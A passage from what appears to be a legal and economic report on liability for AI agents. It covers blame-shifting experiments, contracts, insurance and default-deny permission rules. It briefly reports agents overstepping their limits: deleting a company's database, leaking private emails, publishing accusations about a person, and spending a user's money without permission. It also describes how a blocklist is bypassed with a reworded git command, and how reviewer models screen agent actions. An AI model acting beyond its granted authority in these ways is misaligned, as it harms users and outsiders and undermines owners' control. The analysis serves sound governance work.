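The researchers were most interested in how participants reassigned the AI system's share of the blame. In the manuscript scenario, three participants first gave the same division: 10 per cent to the author, 40 to the company, 35 to the editor and 15 to the AI system. One then moved all 15 points to the company. Another raised the other three shares in proportion, to 12, 47 and 41 per cent. The third chose 25 per cent for the author, 30 for the company and 45 for the editor. Under comparative negligence, the author could claim $90,000 on the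 first participant's figures but only $75,000 on the third's, although both had initially assigned him 10 per cent.

The researchers call this movement "blame leakage" and measure it in two ways. The first measure assumes that the company should absorb all the blame participants had assigned to its AI. On that basis, blame leaked to the user, the victim or both in 71 of 97 sets of answers (73 per cent). The second assumes that everyone's share should grow in proportion, and on that basis blame leaked in 26 of 95 (27 per cent). The lower figure is better evidence of a tendency to shift blame onto people, since the higher one includes participants who merely scaled up their original shares. The higher figure still matters for victims, because proportional scaling also reduces the damages of anyone partly at fault. Leakage to the user resembles Elish's "moral crumple zone". Some participants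 may just have changed their minds, since no comparison group answered twice with the AI system still on the list.

Participants were better at ranking the parties than at assigning them shares of fault. When one party had more of a duty or ability to prevent the harm than another, participants assigned it at least as much fault in 84 per cent of comparisons. But when a participant had described two parties in exactly the same terms, the shares they gave them were within ten percentage points of each other only 37 per cent of the time. This inconsistency is a good reason to distrust rules that depend on whether a party's share is 49 or 51 per cent.

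The last phase tested whether jurors would adjust their percentages to get round such rules. Some participants learned about joint and several liability, applied either to any share of fault or only to shares of at least 51 per cent. Others learned about contributory negligence or the 50 per cent bar, and a comparison group learned only rules without thresholds. Of the 258 sets of answers from people who had learned about a threshold, 10 crossed it, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group. None of the four rules had a statistically significant effect by itself, but together they made a result that favoured the victim 3.9 percentage points more likely (95 per cent confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6).

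The participants who crossed a threshold didn't mention the money. One lowered the victim's fault from 50 to 49 per cent and gave the same reasons as before. Another raised the company's fault from 10 to exactly 51 per cent, assuming that the company had led the editor to believe the manuscript would be safe. That detail was not in the scenario.

With so few crossings, the experiment can't rule out a substantial effect. For the 51 per cent rule, the interval runs from a small decrease to an increase of nearly 15 points. Only about a quarter of the relevant answers were close enough to the threshold to test contributory negligence properly. A 2012 study by Best and Donohue also found some evidence from real trials that juries are less likely to put more than half of the fault on a victim in states where doing so would bar the claim.

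Unlike real jurors, the participants also all had at least a bachelor's degree, and each decided alone after reading a one-paragraph story, without hearing from witnesses or lawyers. Only the data-loss scenario involved an agent taking a harmful action by itself. Because one company was both developer and deployer in every scenario, the experiment provides no evidence about how jurors would divide fault between a developer and a separate owner.

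The researchers propose joint and several liability for everyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI. They note that Nevada and Oregon, which otherwise prefer several liability, keep joint liability for some kinds of pollution. The proposal would help when blame shifts to a user who can't pay, since the victim could collect from the company. It would not help when blame shifts only to the victim, which happened in 23 of the 97 cases. In those cases, it would be better to tell jurors to attribute the AI system's conduct to its owner, as they would attribute an employee's conduct to the employer. Colorado's rule partly addresses this problem in discrimination cases, because it divides fault only between developers and deployers and gives no new reason to blame the claimant.

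### How shares affect care

Apportionment also affects how much care each party takes to prevent harm. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $1 per task and cuts the expected loss from $10 to $2. The safeguard is worth having because it saves $8 for $1. But if the developer bears a fixed 10 per cent of losses, the safeguard cuts its expected share only from $1.00 to $0.20. The developer would be spending $1 to save $0.80, so it leaves the safeguard out.

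In the economics survey *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell (2005) writes the total cost of an activity as x + p(x)h, where x is spending on care, p(x) is the probability of an accident given that spending, and h is the harm. The best level of care minimises this total. The safeguard costs $1 and reduces expected harm from $10 to $2, so it lowers the total from $10 to $3. A developer that bears only a share s of the harm instead minimises x + s·p(x)h. It installs the safeguard only if 8s is more than 1, that is, if its share is above 12.5 per cent.

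When a safeguard prevents less harm relative to its cost, the developer must bear a larger share of the damages to have a reason to install it. If this safeguard cost $3, it would still be well worth having, since it saves $8 in total, but a developer with a fixed 30 per cent share would save only $2.40 and leave it out. If joint and several liability raised the developer's share to 80 per cent, as in the burst-pipe case, the developer would save $6.40 and install it.

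Full liability solves the problem because a developer that pays for all the harm has the same costs as society. A negligence standard can also solve it. If courts treat leaving out the safeguard as careless, a developer that installs it pays $1 and owes nothing for the accidents that still happen, while one that leaves it out faces the whole expected loss of $10 if nobody else was careless.

Several liability reduces the damages the developer can expect to pay if others were careless too. If it bears 5 per cent of the fault, leaving out the safeguard costs it only 50 cents. In Shavell's model this hardly matters, because everyone takes due care once courts set the standard correctly. It seems more likely to matter for AI agents, since courts have not yet settled the standard and some owners have too little money to worry about a lawsuit. Joint and several liability restores much of the developer's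 incentive by making it pay the shares of those who can't.

Negligence still leaves the remaining $2 of expected loss with victims. A careful developer therefore treats each task as costing $1 when its full cost is $3, and will run tasks that are worth only $2 to anybody. Shavell calls this an excessive level of activity. The excess could add up quickly with agents, which can repeat a task millions of times. Strict liability avoids the problem because the developer pays the $2 as well. Courts also need less information under strict liability, because they must determine the harm but not how much testing would have been sensible or how much the developer did.

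Victims can often take precautions too, but full compensation gives them less reason to. If the bookseller expects to recover every dollar, he has little reason to answer the alarm. Shavell therefore pairs strict liability with a defence that reduces or bars the claims of careless victims. But no ordinary liability rule gives both sides the right incentives for both how much they do and how carefully they do it, because the same loss can't fall entirely on each of them.

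Joint and several liability can also weaken a party's incentive to take precautions if that party can't cover the full loss. Suppose an agent builder has $60,000 and can limit how many records its agent sends in one email, which would reduce the loss from a leak from $200,000 to $100,000. If it bears 30 per cent under several liability, the limit reduces what it owes from $60,000 to $30,000. Under joint and several liability with an insolvent owner, it loses its entire $60,000 with or without the limit, so it gains nothing from adding it. Kornhauser and Revesz found this "domino" effect in a model of two firms that dump waste in the same landfill, and concluded that neither rule is always better when the parties may be unable to pay.

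### The cheapest avoider

A simpler idea, which the legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed, is to put the loss on the "least-cost avoider", the party that could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost. In the burst pipe case, the tenant could have added "but don't let the pipes freeze" to her request, but only if she knew that the agent could turn off the boiler, and the effort of finding that out counts as a cost. The developer could have set a minimum temperature once for every building. If that took $20,000 of work and 10,000 buildings use the agent, it comes to $2 per building. The property company might have paid a technician $200 to disconnect the boiler controls. On those figures, the developer should pay.

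Shavell notes that this reasoning assumes any one of the parties could prevent the accident alone, which is often untrue of agents. A minimum temperature would have protected the bookshop, but it would not stop the same agent from unlocking the building's front door for a stranger. Narrowing the agent's access would prevent both, but the property company has no reason to do that if the developer always pays. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) accepts the cheapest-avoider principle but warns that where several parties can each reduce the harm, any party not exposed to liability will invest too little in doing so. In its example, a human supervisor who approves an agent's last step is exposed to liability, while the designer of the memory system that caused the error is not.

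The same work says that no jurisdiction has yet allocated this liability deliberately. Colorado now has, at least between developers and deployers in discrimination cases, but it divides liability by relative fault rather than by who could have prevented the harm most cheaply. The two approaches can give quite different results. A jury might put most of the fault on an employer that never checked whether its software rejected older applicants, even if the vendor could have run one test for all its customers at a fraction of the cost.

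## Shifting liability by contract and insurance

A court's division of damages doesn't always determine who finally pays, because the companies behind an agent have usually agreed beforehand how to share a loss, and some of them can pass it to an insurer.

### What the contracts provide

A warranty is a promise about a product's quality. American sales law implies some warranties, such as a promise that goods are fit for their ordinary use, unless the seller disclaims them. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which apply to business customers, therefore supply its models "as is", with no promise that their output is accurate. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) add that an agent's actions may not "operate as you intended". The disclaimer is in capitals "to make sure that you see it", because American courts generally enforce such disclaimers only if they are conspicuous.

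A liability cap limits what one party to a contract can recover from the other. Anthropic's business customers can recover at most the fees they paid in the previous 12 months, even for negligence or a defective product, and nothing for lost profits or lost data. OpenAI's business cap is also 12 months' fees, with exceptions such as gross negligence (extreme carelessness), and ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* shows that the January 2026 version kept this cap. For individuals, the cap is $100 or, if greater, six months' fees at Anthropic and 12 months' fees under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026). Someone who pays $20 a month could recover at most $120 from Anthropic or $240 from OpenAI, far less than the nearly 4,000 euros Heyneman paid to attend Davos.

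An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses, including what they owe to outsiders. OpenAI and Anthropic both indemnify their business customers, but only against claims that the service or its output infringes intellectual property. The customers indemnify the developers against a wider range of claims. OpenAI's business agreement of May 2025 requires a customer to cover any outsider's claim related to an application the customer built on OpenAI's models. Anthropic's business customers have to cover claims about data they supplied or about uses that broke Anthropic's rules.

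Those rules, often called acceptable-use terms, affect liability because breaking them can trigger an indemnity or remove a protection. Cognition's *Enterprise Terms of Service* (2026) forbid customers to process bank account numbers with the coding agent Devin. A shop that gave Devin a refund file containing such numbers would break the contract even if nothing leaked. Anthropic's consumer terms forbid using an agent's actions to gain unauthorised access to a system. It is debatable whether a user breaks that rule if she asks an agent to book a pilates class and it gains such access without being told to.

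Some terms deal with agents specifically. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make users "responsible for actions [agents] take and content they share on your behalf". Users must also set limits, review what the agents do and answer for any purchases. Anysphere's coding tool, Cursor, can run code without asking first. Under Anysphere's *Terms of Service*, as they stood in September 2026, anyone who switches this on is "assuming all risks associated with the execution of automatically generated code", including data loss. Because of that clause, a company that lost its database as PocketOS did would find it very hard to recover anything from Anysphere.

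### Where $100,000 comes to rest

Suppose the shoe shop's leak costs its other customers $100,000 in total. A court puts 30 per cent of the fault on the model developer, 50 per cent on the agent builder and 20 per cent on the shop. The builder bought the model on terms like OpenAI's, so it must cover the developer for claims about the builder's own application. The shop rented the agent on terms like Anysphere's, which require customers to cover claims that their data violated someone's privacy.

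| Party | Share set by the court | After the builder covers the developer | After the shop covers the builder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | $30,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Agent builder | $50,000 | $80,000 | $0 |
| Shop (owner) | $20,000 | $20,000 | $100,000 |
| Customer with the boots (requester) | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The shop bears the whole loss, although it was the least to blame of the three companies. It can't realistically pass any of the loss to the customer, since no court is likely to enforce a term that makes her pay for a leak because she asked for a refund.

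The shop does little better if the victims first collect the full $100,000 from it. It could then claim $50,000 from the builder, but if the shop pays $200 a month and the cap is six months' fees, it would get only $1,200. The shop has no contract with the model developer, so no cap limits its claim for the other $30,000. But the developer would then claim that amount from the builder, and the builder would claim it from the shop.

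Courts might not enforce all of this. Many American courts won't make one company pay for another's carelessness unless the contract clearly provides for it, so some of the loss might stay with the developer or the builder. Large customers also negotiate their own terms.

### What a contract can't do

The man who lost $3,000 never accepted the builder's or the model developer's terms. He can sue either of them, and neither can use its liability cap against him. The same goes for Shambaugh and for the stranger on the gym's waiting list. The shop might have a better argument, because the man presumably accepted its terms of sale when he bought his shoes.

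An indemnity is also limited by what the company that gave it can pay. If the shop has only $20,000, the builder has to bear the other $80,000.

Even between the parties, the law restricts these clauses. California law governs Anthropic's business terms outside Europe, and in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the state's Supreme Court held that a contract can't limit damages for wilful injury. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive goes further and bars manufacturers from limiting by contract what they owe an injured person. Under the directive, the family whose photographs an agent erased could claim their full loss, even if they had accepted terms with a $100 cap.

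### Who should carry the risk?

The Future of Life Institute complains that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller companies with "little ability to test or fix the underlying model". Its model bill on catastrophes would void such terms and bar liability waivers and forced arbitration.

Developers present liability caps as a condition of the deal. Anthropic's business terms call the limits "an essential basis of the bargain", and both its consumer terms and Anysphere's state that the company would not offer the service on the same terms without them. Developers have a reasonable argument for this. A developer that charges $2,400 a year often can't tell whether a customer will use the model to write slogans or to move money. The customer knows, and can limit the agent or buy insurance accordingly. Without caps, the developer would have to raise its prices to cover the risk,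 and customers with low-risk uses would help pay for accidents in high-risk ones. Anthropic's business cap is also mutual, so it generally protects the customer from large claims by Anthropic.

This argument is fairly convincing about access, which the owner controls, but much less convincing about the model. The shop can block the agent from its refund file, but it can't retrain a model that fails to follow instructions. Even the agent builder can usually only test the model and add checks around it. A better contract would leave the owner with losses from excessive access and make the developer pay more than a few months' fees for faults that only the developer could fix. A large bank may be able to negotiate such terms, but a shoe shop has to accept the standard ones or not use the agent.

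The AI LEAD Act would restrict these contracts directly. According to Durbin and Hawley's summary of the bill, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, section 201 would make a term unenforceable if it waived a right, restricted where or how someone could bring a claim, or "unreasonably" limited liability for harm from an AI system. The section covers contracts between developers and deployers as well as contracts with consumers. It would probably bar enforcement of the compulsory arbitration clauses in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's business terms.

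Courts would have to decide which caps were unreasonable. A $100 cap on a $100,000 loss looks hard to defend, while one that two large companies had negotiated might survive. The effect on indemnities is less clear, because an indemnity doesn't reduce what anyone owes the victim. In the example, if a court struck out the caps but not the indemnities, the shop would still bear the whole loss. The bill would apply to any lawsuit filed after it became law, even one over earlier harm, so companies could not count on contracts they had already signed.

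Another part of the bill could hurt small owners. It would make the deployer liable in place of a developer that was insolvent or out of reach of American courts. The deployer could ask the developer to repay it, but a claim against a bankrupt company is worth very little. A shop that rented its agent from a start-up would in effect guarantee the start-up's debts to injured people.

### What ordinary insurance covers

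Businesses usually buy several policies, each for a different type of loss.

| Loss | Policy most likely to pay | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| A heating agent's mistake bursts a pipe and ruins a bookshop's stock | General liability, for property damage | The insurer has excluded generative AI |
| A company's agent publishes false accusations about someone | General liability, for "personal and advertising injury" | The insurer has excluded generative AI from this part of the policy |
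| A refund agent emails out customers' bank details | Cyber | Nobody broke in |
| A software firm's agent deletes a client's database | Professional liability, also called errors and omissions | The policy excludes AI, or doesn't mention it |

General liability policies normally don't treat electronic data as property, so the deleted database needs a different policy from the ruined books. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that cyber insurers spent years defining what counts as a hack, and that agents are raising new questions about the definition. The refund agent had permission to open the file, so a cyber policy that requires unauthorised access wouldn't pay, although many cyber policies also cover accidental disclosure.

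Many insurance policies don't mention AI. A think-tank's September 2026 report warned that this silence could lead to disputes over cyber and professional claims (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*). American courts usually interpret an ambiguous policy against the insurer that wrote it, so the owner may still win such a dispute. But a small shop may need the money long before a court rules.

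### AI exclusions

Insurers are now writing exclusions for some policies that had been silent on AI. In 2025, W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, drafted one that excludes any "actual or alleged use" of AI from professional and directors' liability policies. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the analytics company Verisk that writes standard policy forms, followed with exclusions for general liability policies from January 2026. According to the law firm Fenwick, the broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury arising out of generative AI. A narrower ISO form removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. ISO's *Exclusion* (2025), for products liability policies, removes cover for bodily injury and property damage.

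Insurers can choose whether to add these forms. Insurance News' *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* reports that insurers have moved from "discussing to implementing" AI exclusions since Verisk released the forms. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November 2026, exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies and most clients had not checked their cover.

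The wording could exclude a great deal. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes the definition of generative AI as a system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses". An agent built on a language model has that ability even when it is switching off a boiler. So the property company's insurer could argue that the burst pipe arose out of generative AI, even though nothing the agent wrote harmed anyone. The company could reply that the pipe burst because of the cold, or because a technician had connected the wrong controls. Courts often read "arising out of" broadly, but they tend to read exclusions narrowly. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over this.

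Fenwick compares the change to "silent cyber". Older policies didn't mention computer attacks, so insurers first excluded these attacks and then sold separate cover for them. AI may go the same way, but for now there is a gap in cover. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally says insurers are removing AI from policies faster than they are adding it. Her company sells evidence about AI risk to insurers, so she has a commercial interest in saying this, but the new forms support at least her claim that insurers are removing AI.

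### Policies written for agents

Since 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London have backed a policy from the start-up Armilla that pays legal claims when an AI tool performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. The policy suits a chatbot whose accuracy falls from 95 to 85 per cent better than it suits an agent that performs as it did in testing but still makes one very expensive mistake.

Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, plans to monitor every agent that a company runs, block bad actions before they happen and cover the remaining risk with its own money, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading. Harbor just raised $10 million* (2026). An insurer that pays for failures has a good reason to block the right actions. But the $10 million Harbor raised would not go far if one faulty model update caused losses at hundreds of its customers on the same day. Ordinary insurers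 also worry about this, because thousands of owners may be running the same model, whereas a fire at one shop doesn't usually spread to shops in other cities.

### Owners who cannot pay

An owner with little money may have too little reason to be careful. Paying a technician $1,500 to restrict the refund agent is well worth it if this removes a 5 per cent yearly chance of a $100,000 leak, which is an expected loss of $5,000 a year. But a shop with only $20,000 can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is $1,000, less than the technician's fee. The shop saves money on average by leaving the agent as it is, and if a leak happens, the victims bear most of the loss unless they can collect from someone else.

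Insurance can correct this if the insurer checks how the shop runs its agent. The insurer might charge $6,000 a year for an agent with full access and $500 for a restricted one. The shop would then pay for the technician, spending $2,000 in the first year instead of $6,000, and victims could collect the full $100,000 from the insurer. If the insurer charged every shop the same premium, insurance would give the shop even less reason to be careful.

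The shop probably won't buy the policy unless it has to, though, because even the cheaper option costs $2,000 and it expects to lose only $1,000 without insurance. This is the main economic argument for compulsory cover, much like the argument for making drivers insure their cars.

In 2020 the European Parliament asked for a law that would make operators of high-risk AI systems carry insurance, with compensation of up to €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for damage to property and some financial losses. The European Commission left the insurance requirement out of its now withdrawn AI Liability Directive. Weil's 2024 article on catastrophic risk suggested requiring insurance from developers of dangerous systems rather than operators. That would be easier to enforce, because there are few such developers, but it would not apply when a shop gives a safe model too much access.

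Compulsory insurance works only if insurers will sell it. If they keep excluding AI, a legal duty to insure would amount to a ban on agents for many small firms. The largest losses might be uninsurable anyway. The Future of Life Institute argues that no insurer could absorb a catastrophe caused by frontier AI. American nuclear law deals with a similar problem by requiring the operator of each large reactor to buy a fixed amount of private insurance, then contribute to a shared fund if an accident costs more than that insurance covers. A few large AI developers could do the same, though they would want a say in one another's safety practices.

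Liability insurance also pays only when the insured is liable. In *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, Haykel (2025) considers no-fault schemes, which would compensate victims quickly from a fund without deciding who was to blame. One of Haykel's examples is OpenAI's agent Operator, which spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission. That sum is too small to justify hiring a lawyer, but a simple claims process could handle it. Such a process could also compensate the man in the hypothetical police case, who spent two nights in custody although everyone had been careful. The drawback is that careful and careless companies might pay the same into the fund, unless it set contributions by risk.

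A fund or an insurer would find it hard to price the risk when nobody knows what an agent might do with an open-ended request. Pricing it would be much easier if the owner could provide a complete list of the actions the agent could take.

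## How a default-deny rule for open-ended requests works

Under a default-deny rule, an agent may take only the actions that somebody has cleared, so the list of permitted actions an insurer would want already exists. Saltzer and Schroeder described this principle in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) as "fail-safe defaults", meaning that a computer should refuse access unless somebody has granted it. They credited the idea to E. Glaser, who had suggested it ten years earlier. Levchenko (2017), in *Principles*, still used their text to teach computer security.

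They argue that the people who write the rules for any large system will overlook something. If they leave a necessary action off a list of permitted actions, the system refuses it, somebody complains, and they correct the list. If they leave a dangerous action off a list of forbidden ones, the system allows it, and perhaps nobody notices until it does damage.

A list of forbidden actions fails easily when a coding agent can write the same command another way. Programmers use the command "git push" to send changes to a shared copy of the code. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, warns that a rule against commands beginning with "git push" doesn't stop the agent from writing "git -C . push", which does the same thing. A short list of exact permitted commands would not have included this unfamiliar version.

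### Three rules with the same name

People use "default-deny" for at least three rules, which treat the request "find me a cheap flight and book it" quite differently:

- The agent refuses the open-ended request itself and does nothing until the user specifies the destination, date, airline and price.
- The agent accepts the request but can't take any action that isn't on a list.
- The agent accepts the request but stops for approval before any action that its permissions don't clearly cover.

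Refusing open-ended requests leaves the least doubt about what the user wanted, but it also removes most of the reason for having an agent, since someone who already knows which flight she wants can book it herself.

A strict list suits work that runs with nobody watching. Claude Code's "dontAsk" mode, which Anthropic recommends for automated jobs and restricted environments, refuses any action that would otherwise prompt the user for approval. Asking for approval makes more sense when somebody is there to answer, and Claude Code's Manual mode asks before most actions that change files, run commands or reach the network.

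Interactive sessions now normally start in a different mode, auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews many of the agent's actions and blocks those that go beyond the request. This isn't a default-deny rule, because an action that nobody listed can still go ahead if the reviewing model accepts it. However, if the reviewing model returns no verdict, the software blocks the action, in line with Saltzer and Schroeder's principle.

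### Allow, ask or refuse

A strict list and a confirmation rule can use the same procedure:

1. Read the request and note what it permits.
2. Have the agent propose one action, including details such as the sum and the recipient.
3. Compare the action with the permissions that people have granted.
4. Allow the action, ask the user about it, or refuse it.
5. Record the action, the rule that decided it and anyone who approved it.
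6. Return to step 2 until the task is finished.

*Agentao* (2026), which describes software for running agents, expresses the decision as a function of the tool, the details of the proposed action, the current state of the system and the policy in force. The function always returns "allow", "prompt" or "deny". The current state matters because the same payment might be fine before the user has bought a ticket but wrong afterwards.

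The software also needs an order for checking conflicting rules. Claude Code checks its prohibitions first, then the rules that require approval, then the permissions, and applies the first rule that matches. A narrow permission therefore can't create an exception to a broad prohibition. If no rule matches, the software refuses the action under a strict list or asks for confirmation under a confirmation rule.

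The comparison should take place outside the AI model. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database had safety rules in its instructions, but nothing enforced them. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on everyday tasks such as editing calendars and deleting files. Every model chose to ask the user less often when doing the task than when judging a description of the proposed action. So a model may judge correctly that it should ask the user and still act without asking.

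Suppose an employee types "find me a cheap flight and book it" into an agent that her employer runs for business travel. The employer allows the agent to read her calendar, search for fares and hold a seat free of charge. The agent may also make payments of up to $600 to airlines if she approves them, but it may do nothing else.

| Proposed action | What the list provides | Result |
|---|---|---|
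| Read her calendar to find the destination and date | Permitted | Allow |
| Compare fares on eight airlines | Permitted | Allow |
| Hold a $310 seat to Denver for 24 hours, free of charge | Permitted | Allow |
| Pay $310 for the seat, with no refunds | Needs her approval | Ask |
| Buy $45 of travel insurance from another company | Not on the list | Refuse |
| Cancel the train ticket she already has for that day | Not on the list | Refuse |

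With a confirmation rule, the agent would also ask about the insurance and the train ticket. If it had a strict list and nobody to ask, it would stop once the seat was held, and she would have to pay for the seat herself.

If her calendar showed two trips, the agent would also have to ask which one she meant. Pochampally treats this as a separate response, because the agent is missing a fact rather than permission. If she answered "Denver", she would have settled the destination but not agreed to pay $310.

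The record matters as much as the decision if the case later goes to court. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes software that checks every action against a written policy and then signs a record of the result. An ordinary log might show only that the agent paid $310, while a signed record could also show which rule applied, what the employee saw on her screen and when she approved the payment.

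### Who writes the list

The owner controls the agent's access, so it usually writes most of the list. The developer supplies the settings that apply if the owner does nothing, and the requester may be able to add her own permissions. In Claude Code, programmers can write their own rules, but their organisation can impose settings that they can't override. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that checks an agent's actions from a separate machine and gives a user's policy priority over the workspace's. The employee would share responsibility for the $600 limit if she could raise it; otherwise, her employer alone would be responsible.

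The built-in policy in *aiAuthZ* blocks everyone but the owner from using an agent's email, files or system commands. That would probably have prevented most of the leaks in *Agents of Chaos*, where agents gave private emails to strangers. The same policy would make the shoe shop's refund agent useless, because nearly everybody who writes to it is a customer. The shop needs a rule that lets customers use the agent but limits what they can get from it.

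How much protection a list gives depends largely on how specific it is. For the flight, each of these permissions would leave a different gap if it were the only one:

| Level | Permission | What the agent could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Use the payment tool | Pay anyone any amount |
| Account | Pay only with the travel card | Spend up to the card's limit |
| Sum | Pay up to $600 at a time | Make ten payments of $600 |
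| Recipient | Pay only eight named airlines | Buy a first-class ticket to the wrong city |
| Reversibility | Buy only tickets that are refundable for 24 hours | Buy a bad ticket that nobody notices until two days later |

A sensible owner would combine several of them. A list that named only tools would not have stopped the refund agent's leak, because the agent needed both the refund records and the email program for its job. The list would also have had to limit each customer to the record of her own order.

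A fixed list is much harder to write for an agent that does many kinds of work. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper mainly from Google, gives the example of an agent with a tool for sending money. The agent needs the tool if the user says "refund the person who sent me money last week", but using it would be theft if she asked for a summary of her inbox. A fixed list has to permit the tool for both tasks or for neither.

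Their system therefore writes new rules for each task. Before the agent starts, a separate AI model writes them from the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools. This model doesn't read emails or web pages, so an attacker can't use them to change the rules. The rules can also depend on what the agent has already done. For the refund, the agent must first look up last week's transactions, and can then send money only to a recipient and in an amount listed there.

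However, Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge that a vague request will produce a broad list, which may permit harmful actions. "Find me a cheap flight and book it" sets no maximum price, so the generated list might allow a ticket at any price. Automatic lists are therefore weakest for open-ended requests, where they are most needed. The employer's $600 limit would still help, as would a confirmation step, which Tiffany and colleagues leave to a separate system.

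A generated list also makes fault harder to assign, since perhaps no human has read it. The requester wrote the vague instruction, but the company that supplied the system knew people would do this and could have added a spending limit. The company seems the better party to hold responsible, at least when the requester was an ordinary consumer.

### The legal effect of each outcome

A default-deny rule in software gives a court better evidence for applying ordinary agency and negligence law, though it doesn't decide who is liable. Suppose the agent asks the employee to approve the $310 ticket, showing her the destination, date and refund terms, and she does. She would find it hard to claim later that the agent had no authority to buy it. If the date was wrong and she missed it, she is partly at fault.

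Yao adds that an informed and specific approval may support a defence called assumption of risk, under which a person who knowingly accepts a danger can't recover damages for the harm it causes. The defence works only against the person who accepted the danger. If the booking also exposed a colleague's passport number, the employee's approval would not weaken the colleague's claim.

If the agent buys the insurance anyway, the evidence points to the developer or the owner. The developer is the more likely defendant if its software misapplied a clear rule, and the owner is more likely if it had turned the check off or left the card details in a file where the agent could use them without the check. But the insurance company never saw the list, so it might still be able to enforce the sale under the rule of apparent authority. The list would mostly help the employer recover the $45 from the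 developer, if their contract allows it.

When a permission is too broad, responsibility shifts to whoever granted it. An employer that let the agent use the travel card without a limit would struggle to blame the developer for a $9,000 ticket. If the employer had accepted the developer's recommended settings, though, the developer should share the blame. The same applies to a small shop that rents an agent and never opens the settings page.

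Refusing an action is usually safest, but it can also cause harm. If the agent that runs a building's heating isn't permitted to restart the boiler in freezing weather, a pipe may burst because the agent followed its list of permitted actions. Erik P's *Response to Consultation*, submitted to the international Financial Stability Board, recommends different rules for different actions. A payment should stop if the system can't verify permission for it, but machinery should move to a safe state instead of shutting down abruptly. An owner that ignored this difference could be careless even if its agent never exceeded its permissions.

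### When a click counts as approval

The agent could ask the employee about the ticket by displaying "Continue?", "Allow payment?" or "Pay $310 for a non-refundable ticket to Denver on 12 March?". She might click "Yes" to any of these, but she would know what she was agreeing to only if she saw the last one.

American courts generally hold people to online terms they accept by clicking, even if they didn't read them, provided the screen gave reasonable notice of the terms. It would be reasonable to treat approvals similarly and count a click as permission only for what the screen showed. Then approving "Continue?" would not authorise a payment, though approving "Allow payment?" might authorise a modest one. If Heyneman's agent had woken him to ask "Shall I confirm with the organisers?", his "yes" would be good evidence that he wanted to go to Davos, but not that he had agreed to pay 24,000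 francs.

Anthropic already applies a comparable rule in Claude Code. The software lets users turn off future prompts about an action only when the current prompt can show everything that doing so would permit. In auto mode, a user can also clear some blocks by telling the agent that a specific action is allowed. "You can force-push" doesn't permit the agent to overwrite the shared copy of the code, because it doesn't name the branch (the version of the code). The approval normally covers one action, so the agent can't rely on it the next day.

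Specific approvals also seem to work better for the agent. In Pochampally's experiment, a model that stopped to ask a question always got the reply "Yes, go ahead with that action." This settled simple questions about permission 97.5 per cent of the time, but was much less reliable for mixed questions. For example, if an agent asks "Shall I book the Tuesday flight, or is the cheaper one on Wednesday all right?" and the user types "yes", the agent can't tell which flight the user wants.

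Even a precise prompt is weak evidence of consent if it was the user's fortieth that hour. If the log records that the user approved a payment half a second after the prompt appeared, they didn't have time to read it. That is evidence that the user was careless, but also that the designer was, because the designer could have seen from the same logs that people weren't reading the prompts. The designer could reserve prompts for decisions that matter, or make the user type the amount before a large payment.

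### Less strict alternatives

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI, discussed many of these ideas in December 2023, when agents could do much less. In one hypothetical example, a user asks an agent to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. The model developer could have made the model more reliable, the company running the agent could have required approval, the user could have withheld the power to buy things, and the airline could have insisted on human consent.

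The paper suggested human approval for the most important decisions, an outright ban on some others, and sensible assumptions for the rest, such as that users would rather not have their money spent. It did not recommend a general default-deny rule. It also warned that an agent might get round a prohibition by emailing a person and persuading them to do the forbidden thing. A list that permits email to anyone is therefore less restrictive than it looks. The paper presented its suggestions as a starting point for agreeing on good practice and did not propose who should be liable.

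Yao's "Reasonable Agent" standard turns similar precautions into a legal duty for developers, who would have to build four things into an agent:

- **Confirmation before high-risk actions.** The agent must describe the action and get approval if it is irreversible, affects outsiders, involves significant money or has legal consequences.
- **Information about reliability.** When the agent gives advice that someone may rely on, it must show its sources and how uncertain the advice is.
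- **Checks during the task.** The agent must periodically check that it is still pursuing the user's goal, for example by renewing its permissions or stopping after a set number of actions.
- **Records.** The company that controls the logs must keep them in a form that nobody can secretly alter.

This is less strict than default-deny because the agent can take low-risk actions that nobody listed. It is also fairly easy for a court to apply, because judges would only have to decide whether the agent had these features and whether they were proportionate to the risk, not whether a model's output was reasonable.

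Yao's approach also fits the way people give instructions. Pochampally asked three computer science students whether an agent should go beyond the user's request, for example by moving a meeting when the user had asked only for a list of conflicts. In 8 of 12 such scenarios, a majority said it should. The AI models were far more reluctant. Three students are too few to show what the public wants, but human assistants often do small things without being asked, and agency law has long recognised that authority can be implied.

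In some cases, though, Yao's standard would be stricter than a list. The agent that attacked Shambaugh had permission to blog about its work, so a list that included "publish blog posts" would have allowed the attack. Yao's standard would have required confirmation because the post made accusations about a real person.

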